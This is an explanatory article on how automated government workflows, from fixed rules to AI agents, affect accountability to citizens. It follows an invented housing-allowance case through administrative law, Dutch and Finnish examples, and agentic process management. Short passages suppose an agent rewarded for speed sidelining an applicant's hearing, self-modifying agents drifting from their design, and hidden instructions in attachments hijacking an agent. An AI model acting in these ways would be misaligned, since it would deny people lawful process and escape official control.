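# Automated Government Workflows and Their Accountability to Citizens

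## Background: government workflows and what accountability requires

An automated government workflow is an administrative process in which software carries out some or all of the steps between a trigger, such as a person's request or a missed tax deadline, and an official outcome. Governments use these workflows for tax assessments, unemployment benefits, building permits, visas and parking fines. Public offices have used computers to calculate payments for decades. Software now also ranks cases by risk, recommends outcomes to officials and, in some areas, issues decisions that no official has looked at. A workflow is accountable to citizens if people who receive its decisions can find out what the authority decided and why, dispute the decision, and have someone answer for it if it was wrong. The terms used to describe the steps come from business process management, while public law and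 the study of administration provide the standards for accountability.

### A housing allowance, from form to payment

A business process, or workflow, is a set of linked steps that turns a request or event into an outcome. The term applies to governments as well as companies. In an invented city, for example, the housing office pays an allowance to tenants with low incomes. A household qualifies if its income is below 1,800 euros a month and its rent exceeds 30 per cent of that income. The allowance is half the amount by which rent exceeds 30 per cent of income. The office may also pay households over the income limit in cases of exceptional hardship.

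Elena, a tenant, earns 1,500 euros a month and pays 700 in rent. She fills in a form on the city's website and attaches her lease. The office checks that the form is complete, confirms her address in the population register and looks up her income in the tax register. It then applies the two conditions and calculates the payment. Thirty per cent of her income is 450 euros, her rent exceeds that by 250, and she is entitled to half of the difference, or 125 euros a month. A caseworker signs, the office sends a letter and the payments start. If the tax register still counted a second job that Elena lost in the spring, it would show an income of 2,100 euros, and the same steps would end in a refusal.

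Business process management (BPM) is the practice of modelling, running, monitoring and improving such processes, usually with software. The manifesto *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) describes what BPM manages as coordinated activities that together serve an organisation's goals. On this description, the applicant's interests count only if the organisation makes them a goal. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) gives the time a case takes and its cost as examples of what analysts measure. Elena's refusal would do well on both measures because it was quick and cost little.

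A process model is a formal description of which steps may or must happen, in what order and by whom. The city's model might require an income check before anyone calculates an allowance, let only a caseworker sign, and require every refusal to explain how to seek review. Analysts usually draw these models as diagrams in a standard notation. A workflow engine is software that runs the model by starting steps, routing cases and tracking deadlines. When Elena's form arrives, the engine opens a case, sends a query to the tax register, places the file in a caseworker's queue and issues a reminder if the file stays there too long. Before each step, it checks the case's progress and whether the user has permission to act. It also records what happened in a time-stamped event log.

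### Four kinds of automation

The engine moves Elena's case from step to step. Other software can do the work within the steps, and the kind the city has chosen matters for her.

With fixed rules, people write the conditions in advance and the program applies them, so the same input always gives the same output. In the housing office, such a program compares 2,100 with 1,800 and returns a refusal. Anyone with the regulation can repeat the test by hand, and would find that the arithmetic is right but the income figure is wrong. Dumas and colleagues consider rules suitable for repetitive tasks whose designers can foresee every situation, and they note that an unforeseen one may force the system to stop or ask for human input. Elena's case is worse, because the program has no rule for a job that has just ended and calculates from the income figure it has without stopping.

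Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that imitates a person's clicks and typing in other programs. Offices use it where two systems have no direct connection. A bot could open the tax register's screen, copy the income field and paste it into the housing system, as a clerk did before. The bot formally makes no decisions, but if the tax office rearranges its screen and the bot copies last year's income instead, the housing office could refuse an application because of the error.

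A statistical scoring model uses patterns in past cases to estimate how likely something is to be true of a new one. Suppose the city has trained a model on earlier applications in which investigators found undeclared income. It gives Elena a score of 0.81, and the office holds back payment on every file above 0.70. Neither number appears in the housing regulation, and the score measures how closely her file resembles certain earlier files, not whether she qualifies. The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook of administrative law, lists risk scores for potential beneficiaries among the uses that can significantly affect people's rights. It also points out that if officials used to watch some groups more closely than others, the training data carry that imbalance into the model. This can happen even when the data and the algorithm are both correct, so checking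 the code would not reveal it.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking its own steps with software tools. The city might give one the goal of settling complete applications within five days, with access to the registers, the office's e-mail and the payment system. If Elena's form and the tax register disagreed, the agent could ask her for a payslip, write to her former employer or issue a refusal. Calvanese and colleagues distinguish automation, which carries out predefined tasks as specified, from autonomy, in which an agent chooses how to act within a process frame, meaning the goals and limits the organisation has set for it. An agent might well serve Elena better than the fixed rule, because it can ask about the discrepancy. But nobody specified its steps in advance, so the process model can't show why it refused an application. The manifesto warns that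 agents built on large language models may break compliance rules and behave in ways that are hard to test and debug. The manifesto and the paper by Dumas and colleagues present designs and arguments, not trials in working offices, and the manifesto calls for empirical research to test its assumptions.

Most real workflows combine these. Dumas and colleagues sort them by whether a person, a rule-based system or an agent carries out each activity, and which of them directs the whole process. They count an activity as manual when a human is the main actor, even if a machine has filled in the data. This is a reasonable description of how work is organised, but a poor guide to what happened to Elena if the caseworker signed a refusal that arrived already completed. A broader definition is better for questions of accountability. Here, an automated decision is one that software produces and that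 affects a person, whether or not someone approves it.

Australian oversight bodies also define automation broadly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for federal agencies, covers systems that decide, recommend, summarise a file or establish facts by matching data. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), recommends that agencies publicly disclose every type of automation they use for decisions, from simple calculators to machine learning.

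### What it means to answer for a decision

In political speech, "accountability" often means little more than good government. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it more narrowly, so that an observer can check whether it exists. He described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but his definition does not depend on that setting.

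In Elena's case, the actor is the housing office, and the forum might be an administrative tribunal. The office has to hand over the file and explain why it took her income to be 2,100 euros. The tribunal asks which months the figure covers and whether anyone looked for a more recent one. It finds that the office relied on an outdated record, sets the refusal aside and orders the city to pay the arrears. The accountability relationship fails if any of these elements is missing. A press release from the city, for example, gives information that nobody can question. Helpline staff may listen to a complaint, but they can't impose consequences if they have no power to change anything.

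Scholars disagree about whether the last element, the possibility of consequences, belongs in the definition, and some would require only reporting and debate. Bovens includes it because it distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information, even if the forum never imposes any consequences. He avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries can be very effective in obtaining redress despite having no power to punish.

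Elena is not quite a forum, because she can ask questions but cannot compel an answer or impose a consequence. Bovens lists five kinds of forum that public bodies face: political forums such as parliaments and voters, courts, administrative forums such as auditors and ombudsmen, professional peers, and clients and interest groups. He is doubtful about clients, because they often lack the means to judge and sanction. In practice, accountability to a citizen therefore depends on whether she can get a stronger forum to act, and on whether that forum can find out enough to judge.

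The forum must also find the right actor. The tax office kept the old job on record, a contractor programmed the income test, a manager decided to trust the register without asking applicants, and a caseworker signed. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, every member, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. Courts often choose the organisation, so they don't have to trace each person's part. Bovens considers the individual approach the most morally adequate, but it requires knowing who contributed what.

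Automation makes that knowledge harder to get, even for people inside the office. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a personnel officer who ranks job candidates with software. She was poorly trained, her managers press her to use the tool for everyone, and she does not know that it is unsuited to this post. If a rejected candidate asks for reasons, her answer will be inadequate even if it is completely honest. The managers who pressed her to use the tool owe the candidate no explanation. Elena's caseworker would face the same difficulty in her place, with a duty to answer but not the knowledge to do so, while the people who have that knowledge would have no such duty.

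### Accountability and its neighbours

Transparency means that people entitled to information about a system or a decision can get it. Explainability means that people can give an intelligible account of why a system produced a particular output. Contestability means that an affected person can, in practice, dispute a decision or a system and obtain a change. Official texts often conflate these with accountability, though the Australian government's ethics principles for AI, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman reproduces, give contestability and accountability separate headings.

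Elena's city could have any one of these and little else. It could be transparent, publishing its regulation and its entire program online, but send her a letter that reads "not eligible" and allow no review. It could keep the system secret but explainable to its engineers, who would use a record of the exact comparison behind each result for maintenance, while applicants never saw it. It could give every refused applicant a fresh decision from an official who disregards the first. Elena would then get her 125 euros, but nobody would tell her what went wrong or answer for it, and the next tenant who had lost a job would receive the same refusal. Or an audit office with confidential access could hold the housing director to account by questioning her, finding the income check defective and persuading the city council to dismiss her. Elena would never hear of the audit and would still be without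 her allowance.

The auditors in the audit example could judge only because they saw the files. Bovens accordingly treats open government as a prerequisite for accountability, though not as a form of it. Accountability requires that the forum have information, but not that the information be published to everyone.

### Direct and indirect accountability

Loi and Spielkamp distinguish two forms of public accountability by who should receive the information. In direct public accountability, the administration answers to the public and must publish what the public needs to control it. In indirect public accountability, the administration answers to auditors, who work on the public's behalf and may do so in confidence.

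Loi and Spielkamp argue for openness partly because publicity deters misconduct, helps outside experts and citizens find faults, and lets people make an informed choice about whether to use a technology. They concede that these benefits are uncertain. The public may control only the few cases that get media attention, a small group of experts may be enough to find the faults, and informed choice means little where the administration offers no alternative, as with Elena's housing application.

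Their other argument is that people in a democracy are entitled to hold those who govern them to account, whether or not they use the entitlement and whether or not decisions improve. Loi and Spielkamp test this by imagining a company that supplies decision software to a government. Its chief executive, who has better ethical and economic judgement than the ministers, quietly builds her own principles into the product, and the community ends up better off. They argue that the community still no longer governs itself, because someone the public cannot call to account is shaping public decisions. They call the result a benign form of technocracy. This argument will not persuade readers who value self-government only for its effects, and Loi and Spielkamp admit that the principle may look less persuasive if the public turns out to be uninterested in the debates that openness is meant to allow,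 or unequipped for them.

Auditing can also satisfy the democratic argument if three conditions hold; otherwise, it is only quality control. First, auditors need a right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers. Second, someone must be able to impose sanctions, though not necessarily the auditor. A legislature can create the right to information and leave punishment to the courts. Third, the auditors must themselves be accountable to the public. When these conditions hold, Loi and Spielkamp see a chain of accountability that runs from the administration through the auditor and the law back to the citizens.

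Loi and Spielkamp then examined 16 guidelines on AI in the public sector, selected from an inventory of 172, and found little awareness that the two arrangements rest on different entitlements. The finding relies on one researcher's coding of the texts. Because they date from 2020 or earlier, it describes how governments and advisers first approached the subject. The distinction remains useful because the two arrangements catch different faults. An auditor who compares thousands of files can discover that the tax register is regularly months out of date, which no single applicant could know, while only Elena knows that her job ended in the spring.

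### The basic duties of administrative law

Administrative law, which governs how public authorities use their powers, gives applicants the most precise standards. Details differ between countries, but five duties recur.

1. **Legal authority.** An authority may act only within the powers that the law gives it, and for the purposes for which the law gave them. Software can raise a question of its own here. In Australian federal law, according to OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which the office that drafts the government's bills issued to agencies, a system that itself makes a decision under legislation needs express legislative authority.

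2. **A fair hearing.** Before an authority decides against someone, it must give that person a chance to present facts and arguments, which requires telling her what evidence it means to rely on. Had the city shown Elena the figure of 2,100 euros in advance, she could have sent proof that the second job had ended. If the program has no place for such a statement, the Council of Europe expects the authority to offer another channel.

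3. **Relevant considerations.** The decision-maker must weigh every factor that bears on the case and leave out those that do not. Elena's current income is relevant. Her resemblance to past applicants who concealed earnings is much harder to defend as a ground for refusal.

4. **Reasons.** The authority must give grounds for its decision, so that the person can challenge them. For an algorithmic decision the Council of Europe asks for the logic of both the algorithm and the decision in the particular case, and regards a generic description of how the system works as insufficient.

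5. **Review.** The person must be able to have the decision examined again, by another official within the authority, by an outside body such as an ombudsman, or by a tribunal or court. Internal review carries most of the load. In its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025), the Law Commission for England and Wales reports that such reviews settle many more social security, immigration and tax claims than courts and tribunals do.

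The Council of Europe drew its principles largely from recommendations that do not bind its member states. It holds that these principles apply to algorithmic decisions just as they do to officials' decisions, but how they apply is less settled. The Law Commission says that public law developed to hold human officials to account, that judicial review is not well suited to scrutinising automated decisions, and that it remains unclear whether an authority may lawfully use an automated system to perform a particular statutory function. It has taken on a project to recommend a legal framework. New Zealand is at a similar point. Its justice minister asked for a review of the field in April 2026, and the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) records that the country has no overarching law, standards or guidance on how agencies should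 automate decisions lawfully and consistently.

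## Where in the workflow the decision is really made

Administrative law attaches duties to decisions, so anyone applying it has to know which step was the decision. The formal decision in Elena's case is easy to identify, because her refusal has a date, a signature and a letter. But by the time the caseworker signs, earlier steps may have left only one possible outcome. Those steps often have no letter, named official or route of appeal.

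### From intake to enforcement

A case in the housing office passes through intake, triage, routing, evaluation, decision and enforcement. At intake, the office turns Elena's situation into data. Suppose the web form takes her income from the tax register, and she can replace the figure only by uploading a payslip within 14 days. The 2,100 euros is then a default that stands unless she acts. If her former employer is slow to answer and she misses the deadline, the workflow engine closes the case as incomplete. Nobody has found that she earns too much, and the office's statistics may not count the case as a refusal.

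Triage sorts cases by urgency or risk. Elena's payment is on hold because her risk score reached the threshold of 0.70, while an applicant with the same income and rent but a score of 0.69 gets the money within days. A manager may have chosen that threshold because it flags about as many files as the investigators can handle.

Routing then places the file in a queue. Only a caseworker can apply the hardship exception for households over the income limit. If the engine sends caseworkers only the files of applicants who ticked a box marked "hardship", Elena will not be considered for the exception, because she believes she is under the limit and has no reason to tick the box. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) covers arrangements like this, in which automated triage determines the type or quality of human judgement a case receives.

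The evaluation step compares 2,100 with 1,800, and the caseworker signs. Enforcement can involve further decisions. If the city had already paid Elena 125 euros a month for six months, it might demand 750 euros back and have the engine deduct it from her other benefits, at a rate that a programmer entered as a constant.

*Fair Pipelines* (2017) contains a formal description of such sequences. In a filtering pipeline, each stage *t* applies a function *f* to a case *x* and returns 1 to pass it on or 0 to stop it. An application succeeds only if every stage returns 1, which means that

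*f*₁(*x*) × *f*₂(*x*) × … × *f*ₜ(*x*) = 1.

Once one stage stops a case, later stages cannot change the result, however carefully people work there. Suppose that 1,000 households qualify, that intake wrongly stops 80 of them, and that caseworkers decide all the remaining files correctly. An audit of signed decisions would find no errors, although 8 per cent of the entitled households received nothing. In fraud control, the harm comes from being passed on to the next stage, because a person flagged at the scoring stage is sent to the investigators. A careful investigation can clear her, but she will still have gone through one when her neighbour did not.

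*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) gives two examples of default values operating on a national scale in the Netherlands. When parents register a birth, the municipality's data go to the agency that pays child benefit, which prepares an application for the parents to check. A computer decided 77 per cent of these cases in 2014. The tax authority largely fills in the roughly 11 million returns it receives each year, and a computer makes about 90 per cent of the decisions. The tax assessment also establishes each citizen's official income, which enters a national database that other agencies use for means-tested schemes.

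A figure calculated for one purpose can thus decide a claim at another agency. In most situations the receiving agency does not check the substance of the data and expects citizens to report mistakes. Corrections may not be passed on properly either. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff could not delete the code for a decision the agency had withdrawn, and could only add a note that it was wrong.

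### Multi-stage profiling

In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) examine how such sequences affect the application of laws that restrict solely automated decisions, chiefly Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They describe multi-stage profiling, in which several automated and manual steps together affect a person. Using stylised examples based on real systems, they identify five difficulties, all of which Elena's case can illustrate.

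An office may involve people adequately in its cases overall and still give one group no human attention, for example if caseworkers read every file except those where the register shows an income over the limit. It may also be unclear whether the decision lies in the score, the hold on payment or the signature. A score could stop anyone's payment but stops only some people's, and the law leaves open whether possible effects count or only actual ones. An earlier automated step can rule out an outcome even if a person takes part later, as when the engine never offers the caseworker the hardship option. Focusing on the last step can also distract from the status and importance of those before it. In her *Jotwell* review (2022), Mireille Hildebrandt calls this perhaps the most significant point, because earlier automated steps shape the choices open to whoever decides at the end.

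Binns and Veale conclude that courts and regulators will struggle to find interpretations that are clear, fair and consistent. They use hypothetical examples, which show that earlier steps in a workflow can determine the outcome, but not how often they do.

A Dutch court reviewed System Risk Indication (SyRI), a multi-stage system that searched for signs of welfare fraud and similar abuses. According to Zouridis and colleagues, an agency such as a municipality asked for an analysis, and a national information agency linked the encrypted files and decrypted those that indicated a heightened risk. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment assessed these hits and reported them to the requesting agency, which could then open an inquiry. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court held that submitting a risk report had no legal effect on the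 person concerned but did affect them significantly. The court gave no opinion on whether SyRI met the full definition in Article 22, but it considered this significant effect when assessing whether the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life. It could therefore scrutinise an early step in the workflow without first ruling that this step was the decision.

Treating every early step as a decision would be unworkable, since the office would then owe Elena notice and reasons even for putting her form in a queue. A more selective test is whether her outcome would have changed if the step had gone differently and everything after it had run as usual. The register lookup was decisive, because she would have received the allowance with an income figure of 1,500 euros. The signature was not, since another caseworker would have signed the same completed refusal. The test needs care when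 either of two steps would have been enough to block payment. If the risk score would have blocked it anyway, correcting only the income or lowering only the score would not change the outcome, so an office that tested them one at a time could present both as harmless.

### From caseworkers to system designers

If early steps settle so much, the people who design them hold considerable power. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how Dutch agencies that handle thousands of similar cases came to work this way. It begins with the street-level bureaucrat, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over benefits or sanctions.

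Student grants once depended on such officials, who knew many of the applicants and judged each one's means. They might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

The grants office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Automating one step required standard inputs from the step before it, so officials had to fit more and more of the assessment into fixed categories. By the early 1980s they did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. A 1986 Act then specified the assessment in detail. Staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and an official looked at an application only if the student objected. Later, students entered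 their own data and the office connected its system to tax and municipal registers, so staff began to have less to type. The office was becoming a system-level bureaucracy, in which most of the important work is building, linking and maintaining systems.

Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor and a judge could each weigh the circumstances. Under the new system, cameras recorded the violation and a central agency's computers issued a fixed fine. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this. At first, the penalty notice did not give the agency's telephone number.

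| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Role of computers** | Store data and support staff | Guide the assessment of cases | Carry out and control the process |
| **Human involvement in individual cases** | Full | Partial | None in routine cases |
| **Central staff** | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| **Legal rules** | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with no discretion in execution |

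One of the change's advantages was that a program does not take into account whether an applicant came by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that the screen-level office may be the worst of the three arrangements, even though an official is involved in every case.

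Discretion had meanwhile moved to the designers, who had to define vague terms and choose which registers to link. In the student grant system, they translated the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. A designer's misreading affects everyone to whom the rule applies, not just one caseworker's files. Bovens and Zouridis therefore regard this work as a form of legislation and want parliament to be able to check and adjust it. In both of their cases, politicians and administrators had approved the transformation bit by bit, through amended regulations and investments in computers, without an explicit debate about whether it was desirable.

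### The discretion that remains

Later research suggests that caseworkers kept more discretion than this account implies. In a 2020 review of that research, Zouridis and colleagues reported that inspectors whose software narrowed their choices acted strategically to protect their discretion. Jorna and Wagenaar (2007) found that officials in system-level bureaucracies still had room for interpretation, and argued that automation had concealed discretion instead of moving it. Rossi, Tuurnas and Stenvall (2024), in *Street-level bureaucrats as policymakers in the implementation of information system*, also treat frontline social service workers as policymakers when a new system arrives.

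Some of this discretion lies in data entry. An official who records a transfer from Elena's brother can enter it as income or as a gift, and the program calculates from that entry. The official's choice may be generous or harsh, but it looks like a fact in the file, so a tribunal may never learn that anyone made a judgement. Officials also have discretion in cases that are not fully automated. Dutch officials still handle child benefit for many children born abroad, because the data are missing or the law is too complicated or expensive to program. They keep discretion over the taxes of many small and medium-sized businesses as well.

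Maintenance also creates discretion, which strengthens the designers' position. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers worked in a separate building and proposed one modest change after another. They had no formal authority, yet they steered much of the software's development. Data analysts in the tax authority looked for patterns that could identify likely fraud or put low-risk taxpayers in a "green lane" with fewer checks. Ministers and senior managers still had to approve such changes, so formal responsibility did not shift.

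These findings show that front-line caseworkers keep some discretion, contrary to the claim that they lose it, but not that they control the process. In the Dutch tax system, fraud rules select the returns that officials see, so the software determines who benefits from their discretion. A forum could also struggle to question the designers about this, because in both the child benefit and the tax system, staff had added to old programs for so many years that even the agencies' own IT experts could not isolate the decision rules.

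### Processes that choose their own steps

People had specified the steps of those programs in advance, however obscure the programs had become. The manifesto *AI-Augmented Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Fournier and colleagues, 2022) proposed systems in which the sequence of steps can emerge as the work proceeds. Such a system selects its steps within a process frame, which may be a complete process model or only a few conditions that must always hold. In the manifesto's example, the cooling fails on a truck carrying perishable goods. The system has the truck repaired at once if the freight is too valuable for any risk, but it may complete the delivery first if speed is the goal and the destination is near.

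The proposed lifecycle has four basic steps: frame, perceive, reason and enact. In Elena's city, officials might frame the system by giving it the income limit, a goal of settling complete applications within five days, and a ban on refusing anyone who has not had a chance to comment. The system would perceive that her form shows 1,500 euros and the register 2,100. It would reason about how to resolve the difference and enact its choice by asking her for a payslip. It would then perceive her reply and begin the cycle again.

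The system can also take three advanced steps at any point. It can explain why it requested the payslip. It can adapt, perhaps by accepting a bank statement if Elena's former employer has closed. It can improve, for instance by requesting recent payslips from all applicants after it detects that the register is often out of date.

Dumas, Fournier and colleagues allow a system to "reframe" itself by revising its goals and constraints in light of what it has learned. Designers can restrict this through meta-framing, which means specifying which parts of the frame the system may change and which only people may change. For example, a transport system might accept temperature deviations of up to 10 per cent on its own but have to notify a person of larger ones.

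In the 2026 manifesto on agentic BPM, Calvanese and colleagues apply framing to groups of agents, each with its own goals and perhaps only a partial view of the process. They separate the normative frame, which sets out what agents must and must not do, from the operational frame, which specifies how to do it. Suppose a university requires an agent to reject late assignments. An operational frame would instruct it to look up the student's name, record the rejection and then send an email. A normative frame could forbid it to delete a rejected assignment without informing the student, and let the agent choose the order of the steps. Administrative law often works similarly, requiring a fair hearing without prescribing every step.

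Besides framed autonomy, the manifesto requires three capabilities of agents:

- **Explainability** is the ability to give the reasons for an action. Agents would need to distinguish what caused a step from what merely came before it, which Calvanese and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. An agent might check the register and then refuse Elena for some other reason.
- **Conversational actionability** is the ability to discuss the process with people or other agents and to act on the conversation. A caseworker could ask why a file had stalled and tell the agent to reopen it. A remark in a chat could then alter a citizen's case, so the office would have to settle who may give such instructions.
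- **Self-modification** takes two forms. Adaptation changes how an agent handles one case, while evolution changes the process for later cases as well.

### Who may change a public frame

A company's management can set the limits for its own processes. The housing office has less freedom, because the city council fixed the income limit and the law guarantees a hearing. The software still makes such limits easy to change. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that lets its agents accept invoices that differ from the agreed price by up to 250 euros. If the company keeps its rules in a shared store, one edit can lower the tolerance to 100 euros for every agent at once. The researchers, who work for the software company SAP Signavio, propose that each department own its rules, with approval procedures and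 separate permissions to read and to edit.

They also propose drawing new rules from experience. If human experts keep correcting agents in the same way, the correction becomes a candidate rule for the store. In the housing office, caseworkers might repeatedly reject payslips from a certain temporary employment agency, and the software might suggest rejecting all payslips from that agency. An official who clicked "approve" would be creating a general rule of evidence that the council had never considered, though it could look like routine maintenance to her.

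Calvanese and colleagues' distinction between adaptation and evolution suggests which changes an agent could be allowed to make. An authority could leave some adaptation to the agent where the law leaves the procedure open, though the agent could still treat applicants unequally, for example by asking Elena for a payslip but refusing her neighbour without asking for one. Evolution is more serious because a lasting change to entitlement, to the evidence people must supply or to their chance to be heard is rule-making, which belongs with whoever has the legal power to make that rule. Meta-framing lets engineers lock these parts of the frame, but which parts to lock is a legal and political question. The parliamentary scrutiny that Bovens and Zouridis wanted for algorithms would therefore have to cover the list of permitted changes too.

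A lock also has to bind the agents. Kirchdorfer and colleagues' store gives agents useful context but does not formally constrain them. Calvanese and colleagues want agents to learn which parts of a frame are useful and which they could treat as lower priorities without violating safety, governance or organisational policies. An agent rewarded for closing files within five days could easily treat a two-week hearing as a lower priority. The manifesto acknowledges a "responsibility gap" when an agent causes harm, since the fault might lie with the developer, the organisation that set the frame, the supplier of the AI model or the interaction of several agents. Self-modification widens the gap, because the agent may no longer behave as anyone designed it to.

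### How far governments have gone

Governments are only beginning to work out answers. In *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026), the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government says it aims to understand what governing with such systems should look like in practice. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income democracies, and the group's members come from governments in several parts of the world. They expect agents to bring real value to public services, but agree that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

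The group reports that nearly all OECD governments have adopted AI. An earlier OECD study, *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI across functions*, analysed 200 uses across 11 functions of government. Both cover AI in general, so neither shows how many public systems choose their own steps. In 2015 and 2016, van Eck studied the Dutch systems that decide most child benefit and tax cases. At the time, these systems used fixed calculations and were not agents.

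The World Economic Forum (2026) advises governments to introduce agents by workflow rather than by department, and gives eligibility assessment, fraud detection, permits and document processing as examples. Much of this work comes before an official's formal decision, and an agent doing it could settle the case at that stage. Because such workflows cross ministries, a citizen might also have to find out which of several authorities had shaped the decision.

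The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) gives more detail on current practice, drawing on interviews with developers, companies and government bodies. The OECD approached 74 organisations, and 25 took part, nine of them Japanese. None reported giving agents unlimited autonomy. They typically restricted agents' tasks and required human approval for irreversible actions, such as making a payment or deleting data. The study did not independently measure these practices, and organisations with weak controls may have been less willing to talk.

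Even if the answers are accurate, the usual safeguard of requiring approval for actions that are hard to reverse fits a benefits office badly. An agent would need approval to pay Elena 125 euros, because the money might be hard to recover, but it might not need approval to refuse her, because the office can reverse a refusal later. Her rent is due in the meantime. This rule protects the budget better than it protects the applicant, unless the office also counts the harm that a delay causes.

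Evidence on how reliably agents follow process rules is thin. Kirchdorfer and colleagues cite studies by Kaltenpoth and colleagues and by Skolik and colleagues in which agents built on large language models carried out processes more reliably when they could retrieve semi-structured rules generated from process models or written descriptions. Kirchdorfer and colleagues also demonstrated their shared store in a procurement scenario. These findings are good reason to give an agent the housing regulation in a form it can use, but the city cannot infer from an improvement over an unguided agent how often a guided one would still break a rule.

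Calvanese and colleagues find that the field lacks comprehensive ways to evaluate agents in business processes. Existing tests may also overstate how well models perform, because a model will score better on questions it saw in training than on new cases. Security is another concern. A housing office reads attachments from strangers all day, and any of them could contain hidden instructions for the agent that processes it. Nobody has a complete defence against this.

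An average success rate would be of limited use to the city, since thousands of straightforward approvals could hide a small number of unlawful refusals. The city would need to know how often an agent refuses someone without first disclosing the evidence, ignores a payslip or fails to pass on a hardship claim. Testers would have to include cases like Elena's, where the records are wrong, and check both each outcome and how the agent reached it.

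## Which decisions may be automated, and who answers for them

The housing office may have no legal power to let its software make decisions, even if it tests the software on thousands of difficult cases and finds no unlawful refusals. Statutes give the power to decide to an authority or a named office-holder, and legislators have mostly assumed that a person would exercise it.

### Why an agency needs legal authority

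Finland's tax administration had automated its assessments for years before the Parliamentary Ombudsman opened an inquiry in 2018 and found that the practice had no basis in law. The legal scholars Heikkonen, Koivisto and Koulu recount the episode in their chapter of a 2024 report for the Nordic Council of Ministers. The Finnish constitution requires a statutory basis for any use of public power. Officials are also personally liable for their acts, a rule that is hard to apply if no official has acted. People could not always tell that a computer had decided their case. The Ombudsman's office also found it unclear how the system had dealt with extra information that taxpayers had sent at the authority's request.

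Requiring a statute also makes practical sense because much of the law on administrative procedure is written for human officials. For example, an official with a personal interest in a case must step aside, and an official who receives a confused question must give advice. When software replaces the official, these rules have no one to apply to, so an agency that automates by internal decision in effect removes protections that the legislature enacted.

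Legislatures authorize automated decisions in different ways. Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act of 2017 does so in one general sentence, which lets an authority decide through a single official, several officials or an automated procedure. Australian federal law usually authorizes them one scheme at a time. Under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the responsible department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and the law treats each decision as that person's own. This approach lets Parliament consider each scheme separately and makes clear who formally decided, although the department head will never have heard of the case.

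Hungary sets general conditions for automated decisions, while sectoral laws mostly determine where automation applies. *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025) explains that a decision can be automatic only if the data are complete, there is no opposing party and nothing requires deliberation. The authority must issue it within 24 hours, compared with 60 days in a full procedure. A dissatisfied applicant has five days to request the full procedure. The main advantage is speed, but five days could easily be too short for someone who needs a former employer's help to show that a record is wrong.

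### Finland's law of May 2023

Finland chose a general law with detailed conditions. Parliament added one chapter to the Administrative Procedure Act and another to the Act on Information Management in Public Administration. Both took effect on 1 May 2023, and agencies that already automated decisions had 18 months to comply, according to the transport agency Traficom.

Finland's main conditions for automating decisions are in chapter 8b of the Administrative Procedure Act (Finlex, 2003). The chapter applies when software concludes a case without a person reviewing and approving the decision. An authority may automate a matter only if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The software must follow processing rules that people drew up in advance from the applicable law. This excludes machine learning from fully automated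 decisions, and would also exclude an AI agent that works out its own steps.

If Elena's city were in Finland, it could probably let software approve households that meet the income and rent conditions, since checking both is arithmetic. But the regulation also allows payments for exceptional hardship, which an official would have to consider using individual judgement before the software could refuse Elena.

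The law also entitles a person to request a full correction, free of charge, from the authority that made the decision or from another that shares responsibility for the data. Software may not decide that request. An authority may omit this option only if it grants what the person asked for and nobody else is affected. Every automated decision must state that it was automated and where the person can find the deployment decision, the formal document by which the authority puts the system into use.

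The information management Act regulates what happens before and after that document. The authority must record its processing rules, show that they are lawful and do not discriminate, test the system, monitor its results and correct errors. It must also record who is responsible for each task.

### What a deployment decision contains

The KEHA Centre, a state agency that supports Finland's employment services, published such a decision in October 2024. It covers employment statements, which the agency issues when a job search starts or ends and which the payers of unemployment benefit rely on. The system uses only fixed rules, including the criteria for sending a case to an official, so the duty to document rules covers routing as well as the final calculation. If a jobseeker volunteers a statement during a hearing, an official must handle it. For at least five years after a case closes,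 the agency can show which rules it applied.

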